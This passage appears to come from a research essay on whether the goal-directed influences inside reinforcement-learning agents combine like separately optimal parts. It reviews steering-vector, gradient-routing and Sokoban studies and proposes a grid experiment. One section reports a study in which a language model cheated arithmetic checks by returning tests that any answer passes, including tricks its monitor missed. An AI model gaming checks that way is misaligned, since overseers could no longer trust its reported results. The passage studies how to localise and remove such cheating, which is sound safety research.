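The maze study, which came a year later, doesn't rule out his perceptual alternative. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that reduced the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is, whereas one that stopped the network from seeing cheese in a particular place should work only near that place, as this one did. In the waiting example, hiding A from part 1 and closing part 1's gate would produce the same logits, so we couldn't tell them apart from behaviour alone.

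### Several goals in the same channels

A follow-up from the University of Cape Town studied a network with more than one goal. In *Heist*, another maze game, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. The summary of this master's thesis, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, reports finding no channels dedicated to individual objects. When the researcher put different objects in the same place, the same channels responded, at different levels. Over an episode, their average activations for different objects were correlated at 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

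Adding the same number to every activation in one layer changed which key the agent went for. In a maze without locks, the agent normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. It could still find its way around. This looks more like one navigation system with an adjustable target than like competing blue-key and green-key influences.

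The order of processing also fits Millidge's alternative. In the third convolutional layer, simple classifiers that read the network's activations could identify the current target with 99.3% accuracy but could predict the direction of movement with only 63.6% accuracy. In later layers, the target became harder to identify and the direction slightly easier to predict. But the network is small, and most results come from a single point in its training. The game may also have encouraged this design, because the keys always come in the same order and the agent never had to weigh one against another.

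Work on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, has found another kind of structure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside an agent with no built-in planner, and changing those plans changed what the agent did. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Certain channels each represent a direction, and a high activation at a location means that the agent will later push a box from there in that direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few moves, so another plan can take over.

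These channels are separable in the sense that researchers can identify what each one does, but a channel for pushing left is part of a plan and has no goal of its own. The channels also contain a forecast of what the whole agent will do, which separately optimal parts lack. A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that some shards might bid for control of a shared planning module, and that only reflexive shards would bid for actions directly. If so, the influence of the shards that bid for the planning module might not appear as separate terms in the logits.

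### Training a network to keep behaviours apart

Engineers can try to create separable parts during training instead of searching for them afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which experience. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiment, an agent in a 5×5 grid learned to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. Its network had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs before a final linear layer. Because that layer is linear, the agent's logits are exactly a gated sum of the two experts' contributions.

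In some episodes, the training program had a label for the kind of square the agent had reached. It updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to select it. In the other episodes, everything was trained as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues could switch off the ghost expert and leave an agent that headed for diamonds, and this worked to some extent even when only 1% of squares had labels. The labelled episodes give each expert something like its own reward, so routing moves the experts closer to the case in the top row of the table in the first section.

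The best evidence on what happens without routing comes from a control in an experiment by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added two equally sized sets of neurons, called adapters, to a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained the adapters on arithmetic puzzles. The model also returned the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by returning a test that every answer passes. A monitor recognized this trick but not two others. When the monitor flagged an answer, only the "forget" adapter learned from it, and the reward stayed the same.

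Before the researchers removed the forget adapter, the model cheated this way on up to 38% of puzzles. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than the starting model. In the control, where both adapters learned from every answer, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles after they removed the same adapter. The contrast was larger in a supervised experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and a prompt that asked it to cheat. The routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks and the unrouted one on roughly 80%, although each result comes from a single training run. Without that prompt, both cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the unrouted model solved more of them correctly.

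So learning from one reward didn't by itself put cheating in one adapter and honest problem-solving in the other. This is evidence that joint training won't always separate influences the way a designer divides the network, but the unrouted model could still have had a separable cheating influence spread across both adapters. Nothing in the control distinguished the adapters, just as nothing distinguishes two parts of the waiting example that start out equal and receive the same gradient.

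Ward and colleagues also found that a part trained only in combination may not work alone. To prevent this, they regularly trained the model with the forget adapter switched off. When they skipped this step in six toy environments, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two and below that of the untrained model in a third. Skipping it made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzles. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a similar precaution in ordinary language-model training, setting the removable parameters to zero on text whose content the model should keep, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

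Separation can also reduce performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used masked gradients to confine memorized text to certain neurons, and the resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even with those neurons in place. As training continued, removing them hurt performance on new text more and more. Confining what some neurons learn evidently doesn't stop the rest of the network from coming to depend on them.

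### Adding steering vectors in language models

Researchers have directly tested whether several steering vectors can be added together in language models. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, describe earlier results as mixed. In a 2024 study, vectors added at a single layer mostly interfered with each other, while a 2025 study had more success with vectors at different layers. Kang and colleagues therefore injected each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they combined a vector for answering in a particular language with one for answering briefly. The combination worked in many cases, but on average it did worse than asking for both in the prompt, and results varied widely between languages.

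Kang and colleagues think geometry explains when addition works. Two vectors at right angles have no component in common, so neither directly strengthens or weakens the other where they are added. The vectors for language and brevity were almost at right angles but overlapped slightly in later layers, and the researchers suggest that this overlap makes the pair less reliable. They may be right, but vectors at right angles in one layer can still interact in the nonlinear layers that follow, and a pattern among three kinds of vector is weak evidence for a general rule.

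In a larger study, right angles weren't enough. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the vectors fixed and trained gates to set the strength of each one from the model's current activations. Their vectors also had little overlap. Across nine models and 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, these were the average scores, out of 100, for achieving both while still answering the question:

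| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both vectors at fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately, then combined | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first one active but fixed | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt, no vectors | 72.4 |

Gurgurov and colleagues argue that separately trained gates are weak in combination because each was trained on activations that only its own vector had altered, but now receives activations that the other vector has altered too. Separately optimal value functions fail for a similar reason, since each is calculated for a future that the combined agent won't bring about. The comparison somewhat favors the joint gates, which had an extra round of training on example answers that showed both attributes. All the gates were trained to predict text rather than to earn reward, so the result concerns joint training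 in general, not reinforcement learning in particular.

Joint training also changed how the gates behaved. In one model with 8 billion parameters, the average product of the two gates' strengths rose from 0.080 to 0.459, so they were more often strongly active together. They had the same sign in 39% of cases, down from 71%. Jeffares and colleagues' jointly trained ensembles also moved in opposite directions, and their outputs cancelled. Gurgurov and colleagues argue that the gates' contributions don't cancel, because the length of the combined vector divided by the sum of the two separate lengths rose slightly, from 0.765 to 0.793. But for two vectors at right angles, this ratio can't fall below about 0.71, whatever their signs, so it is weak evidence of how they interact in later layers. The change in the gates is better evidence. How strongly a jointly trained gate applies its vector depends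 on the other gate it was trained with, much as part 2 in the waiting example became a correction to part 1 when B never appeared without A.

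## What experiment could settle the question?

No published study appears to have trained agents on separate rewards and on one common reward in the same environment, then checked which composition theorems hold for the agents' parts. Several studies have run pieces of this experiment, and one LessWrong post proposes a test of shard theory.

### Doughnuts and mirrors

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* describes a grid where each square may hold a doughnut or a mirror. The agent can move in four directions or eat a doughnut. The suggested reward is +1 for eating a doughnut and −10 several steps later, or 0 for eating one after looking in a mirror, with perhaps +0.5 for avoiding a room with a doughnut. A researcher would train the agent, then look for a table that maps each context to bids for the two shards, Fatman and Littleboy, and predicts the agent's actions.

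In the comments, the post's author gave a condition for the shard model to fail, using the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Suppose the agent has a cheese shard and a top-right-corner shard, with the distance from the cheese as the context. The model fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behaviour, or if the function doesn't compress the observations, for example because it just lists every situation along with the agent's move. A commenter asked whether the assumption that shards are fairly farsighted maximizers of expected utility is what prevents people from explaining any behaviour as a shard's bid. The reply was "Basically, yes." A farsighted maximizer is very close to a separately optimized part, so the theorems might cover this version of shard theory.

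Mini and colleagues have in effect run most of the maze test. When they tried 11 measurements of each maze one at a time, six predicted the network's choice better than always guessing "cheese". Their formula with three distances did better than any single measurement on mazes they hadn't used to fit it. The formula has only three coefficients and a constant, so it is far shorter than a list of thousands of choices, and the shard model passes, at least roughly. But a network with no separable parts could produce the same regularity, so passing doesn't show whether any theorem applies.

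The proposal also leaves out much of what a test of the theorems would need. It has no second agent for comparison, doesn't quantify compression, and doesn't specify whether bids add or multiply, or whether two doughnuts count twice. The reward also might not produce both shards. With a discount of 0.9, the loss of 10 outweighs the gain of 1 unless the loss comes at least 22 steps later. An agent that learns properly from delayed rewards would therefore stop eating doughnuts, and little of Fatman would remain. The author would prefer a reward that reliably produces a chosen set of shards, but doesn't have one.

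### Four agents in one grid

The design that follows is a proposal, and nobody has run it. It borrows the 5×5 grid from Cloud and colleagues, in which reaching either of two kinds of square ends the episode. Here the squares are A and B, each pays 1, the discount is 0.9, and the agent can also stay where it is. Some episodes contain only A, some only B and some both. Four kinds of agent learn in this grid:

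| Agent | How its parts form |
|---|---|
| Separate parts | One part learns from A alone and one from B alone, and the researcher combines them afterwards |
| Own rewards, joint policy | Each part estimates the value of its own goal, given what the combined agent will do |
| Gated parts, one reward | Two sets of logits, multiplied by gates and added, learn together from A plus B |
| Ordinary network | It has no built-in parts and learns from A plus B |

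All four kinds of agent should have the same number of parameters and training steps. Each kind also needs many copies, as in the comparison by Dulberg and colleagues, who averaged results over 50 networks of each. The common reward here is exactly the sum of the separate ones, unlike in their comparison. The agents should share a learning algorithm where possible. Policy gradient with a bonus for randomness would work even for the separate parts, as long as a value network supplies the missing constant in each state.

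Cloud and colleagues have already trained something like the gated agent. When they removed gradient routing from their two-expert network, gating alone didn't make the experts specialize reliably. This is the expected result, because their grid contained both kinds of square in every episode, and in that case training determines only the parts' total. Both experts also received the full state. In the proposed agent, part 1 receives only the walls, the agent's position and the location of A, and its gate is open only when A is present. Part 2 receives the same information about B, and its gate works the same way. Because the researcher knows what these parts are, the gated agent can be used to check any method for finding parts in the ordinary network.

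The main variable is how often A and B appear together in training. The waiting example suggests which values to try. The table shows where exact gradient ascent stops at a temperature of 0.1 when the remaining episodes are split evenly between A alone and B alone.

| Episodes with both goals | Part 1's logits for Left, Right and Wait | Chance of waiting when both goals are present | Reward collected, out of 1 |
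|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (10, 0, 9.4) | 99.97% | 0.003 |
| 1% | (5.0, 0, 4.2) | 94% | 0.40 |
| 10% | (4.3, 0, 2.7) | 59% | 0.88 |
| 33% | (4.3, 0, 2.3) | 41% | 0.93 |

Most of the change happens when fewer than 10% of episodes are joint, so an experiment that compared only 0%, 50% and 100% would miss it. Even one joint episode in a hundred moves the parts a long way from their separate optima.

### The first maze with both goals

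The clearest test uses agents that have never encountered goals A and B together. The researcher freezes their weights, then puts both goals in the grid. Because the agents no longer learn, every test maze counts as a first encounter.

If an agent adds up separately optimal values, it should approach a goal and stop just short of it. Suppose A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor, 10 steps apart, and the agent is one step from A. Entering A is worth 1 to part 1 and nothing to part 2, because it ends the episode. Staying put is worth 0.9 to part 1 and $0.9^9=0.39$ to part 2, a total of 1.29, so the agent stays. Without the option to stay, it would step back, which has a total of 1.24, and then forward again. In general, if the goals are $D$ steps apart, the agent stops short when

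$$\gamma+\gamma^{D-1}>1$$

With a discount of 0.9, this holds for any distance up to 22 steps. In the middle of the corridor, stepping towards either goal is better than staying by less than 0.01, so an agent with a bonus for randomness would wander there for a while before heading to a goal.

The closest existing test is in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, which compares combination rules on small grids. When one goal is on the left and the other on the right, the summed soft Q-functions fail to commit, while GPI does well. Both do badly on another task, which the paper calls "tricky". The paper also proves that subtracting a correction makes the sum exact:

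$$Q_b^*(s,a)=b\,Q_1^*(s,a)+(1-b)\,Q_2^*(s,a)-C_b(s,a)$$

Here $b$ is the weight on the first reward, and $C_b$ depends on how much the two policies will differ in later states. In the waiting example with equal weights and a temperature of 0.1, the correction is 0 for Left and Right and 0.36 for Wait, which lowers the score for Wait from 0.94 to the correct 0.58. An agent whose parts are separately optimal could commit at once if it had also learned this correction, but training an ordinary network on A alone and B alone would not teach it the correction.

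GPI predicts an immediate choice, as does a winner-take-all gate, which lets the part with the larger gate decide alone. Without overlap, all three agents with built-in parts should hesitate if they add their parts' scores, because each part learns as if it were the only one. The open question at this setting is how the ordinary network behaves. At higher overlaps, the three agents should also differ from one another. The parts with their own rewards should add up correctly, the gated parts should compromise, and the separate parts should still stop short.

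### GPI or a dominant gate?

An agent that commits at once could be using GPI or letting one gate win outright, so the experiment needs a situation in which the two lead to different choices. Suppose the researcher trains new agents in a grid where B pays only 0.2 and doesn't end the episode. At test time, A is six steps away by two equally long routes, and B lies three steps along one of them. For a policy that pursues A, both routes are worth $0.9^5=0.59$ in reward A. GPI re-evaluates that policy on the total reward, which makes the route through B worth $0.59+0.2\times 0.9^2=0.75$, so an agent using GPI takes that route. If A's gate wins outright, the agent has no reason to prefer either route and should take each about half the time.

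An agent might also take B's route because B's gate won. To check for this, the researcher can put B in a dead end three steps away. If the agent ignores B there and goes to A, B's gate doesn't win at that distance.

Cloud and colleagues' agent behaved much as we would expect if the gate were dominant. After they gave the diamond expert full control, the agent almost never headed for a ghost alone, but it walked onto one that was on the shortest path to the diamond. The researchers wanted the agent to avoid ghosts, but the diamond expert had never learned from a penalty for reaching one.

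GPI also needs information that the frozen agents lack, namely how much B the policy for A collects. Measuring this takes experience with both goals present, so the GPI agent would need its own evaluation run before the test. If an ordinary network chose the route through B without such experience, that would be better evidence of planning than of GPI.

### Extracting and measuring the influences

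To find influences in the ordinary network, the researcher would remove activations (ablation), add steering vectors and use activation patching. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes patching as copying an internal state from one run into another and measuring whether the behaviour returns. Here the researcher would copy the state from a run in a maze with A into a run in the same maze without A.

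*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) offers a useful protocol for steering, used on a grid with two routes to one goal. It fixes the layers before fitting anything, chooses the intervention strength using only validation data, and includes random activations as a baseline. By contrast, Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of their single-activation edit by hand on one maze.

**Do the influences add?** Let $z$ be the logits with nothing removed, $z_{-A}$ and $z_{-B}$ the logits after removing one influence, and $z_{-AB}$ the logits after removing both. Each is a list with one number per action, minus the average of that list, since constants don't affect behaviour. The interaction is

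$$I(s)=z(s)-z_{-A}(s)-z_{-B}(s)+z_{-AB}(s)$$

The interaction $I$ is zero for a gated sum. If A's gate excludes B entirely and no preference remains after removing both parts, then removing B alone changes nothing and $I$ equals minus B's own logits. Mini and colleagues applied two steering vectors at once but didn't calculate an interaction.

**Does an implied reward predict new behaviour?** The researcher would use Garg and colleagues' formula to fit a reward to each influence in half of the mazes. The reward could depend only on a few features, such as reaching A, reaching B and staying put. The researcher would then solve the other mazes, where the walls have moved, for that reward to predict action probabilities. These predictions should be more accurate than those of a simple habit that repeats the same action in the same square. Garg and colleagues say their method copes well with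 changes in the environment and generalizes to new goals when it learns from experts.

Outdated values can also cause a wrong prediction. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, simulated agents had to reach the same goal after barriers moved. Agents that relied on stored action values often failed if the new path led away from the goal. Agents that used successor features made similar errors at first but adapted after a few trials. The separate parts certainly have their own rewards, so their errors indicate how much error to expect from the way a network stores its values.

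The researcher can pool the implied rewards from all the trained networks and count how many independent ones, or features, are needed to reproduce nearly all the rest. If the influences are separately optimal, two features should be enough. Unrelated influences could need many more, because a 5×5 grid with five actions has up to 125 combinations of square and action for one placement of the goals. The count means little with only a few networks, because two rewards never need more than two features.

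**Are the bounds better than chance?** Many pairs of parts produce the same total, so a bound based on the extracted pair should be tighter than bounds based on arbitrary pairs. A fair comparison keeps the total and replaces the difference between the parts with a random function of the same size. In the waiting example, the compromise parts (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4) differ by (1, −1, 0). Replacing this difference with (0, 0, 1.41) gives the parts (0.5, 0.5, 1.11) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.31) without changing the agent's behavior. Adamczyk and colleagues' residual bound can then test how well part 1 of each pair predicts reward A, for which the true value of waiting is 0.9. The compromise part gives a range of 0.9 to 5.4, which is wide but half the width of the random part's range of −3.5 to 5.5. If an extracted pair's bounds were no tighter than those of most random splits, the pair would give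 no useful basis for applying the theorems.

### What each result would favour

| Result in the ordinary network | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| It stops one step short of a goal. The influences add, and their implied rewards need about two features and survive moved walls | The influences are close to separately optimal, so the theorems about optimal parts apply |
| The influences add, but their implied rewards change with the walls and their bounds are no tighter than those of random splits | Shard theory is right about the influences, and the theorems about optimal parts don't constrain them |
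| It commits at once, and removing the losing influence changes nothing | Shards compete for control, and a gated sum is the wrong formula |
| It commits at once, and no intervention changes one goal's influence without changing the other's | The network has no separable parts, or a single planner chooses its target |

The results could well differ between training conditions. A network might fit the first row if none of its training episodes contained both A and B, but fit the second if 10% of them did. That would support the view that overlap in training determines whether the theorems apply.

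### Confounds

**Interventions can push a network outside its training range.** Cloud and colleagues warn that if a module takes control in states that another module used to handle, there is no reason to expect it to do well there. In the gated agent, closing part 2's gate in a joint maze leaves part 1 to act alone, which is familiar if some training episodes contained only A but new if A and B always appeared together. A partial intervention is a useful check, because in a gated sum, closing a gate by a tenth changes the logits by a tenth as much as closing it completely. If the full effect is very different from ten times the partial effect, either the influence doesn't combine linearly or the network has left its normal range. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control.

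**The network may represent a goal more than once.** Removing one copy might change nothing while removing both changes a lot, and two influences that add could appear to interact. Mini and colleagues' network had this redundancy. Deleting A from the network's input removes every copy, so comparing that effect with the internal intervention's shows how much the intervention missed. But deleting A can't distinguish pursuing A from detecting it.

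**The two goals may use the same circuit.** Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a square, from a disposition, which determines the square the network heads for. If A and B use the same path-finding circuit, ablating it removes both influences, even if the dispositions are separate. An intervention on one goal should therefore leave the agent able to reach the other in mazes that contain only that other goal.

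**Some methods make the parts add up automatically.** Suppose a researcher removes A and records the change in the logits, then removes B as well and records the further change. These two changes plus the remaining logits always equal the original logits, whatever the network's structure. Removing B first gives the same changes for A and B only if their interaction is zero. Fitting a gated sum to the network's outputs has the same problem, as does any intervention just before a final linear layer. Researchers testing additivity should therefore intervene before some of the nonlinear layers.

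**The network might also hesitate simply because it has never seen a maze with two goals.** One control is to place A next to an unfamiliar object that has never given a reward. If the network hesitates there too, adding up values doesn't explain it. A stronger control is to train new networks with a discount of 0.5, and with a lower temperature because this discount leaves distant goals with very little value. The condition for stopping short then fails for any two goals more than two steps apart, so an agent that adds separately optimal values should walk straight to one of them. The maze is just as unfamiliar at either discount, so hesitation caused by novelty should remain.
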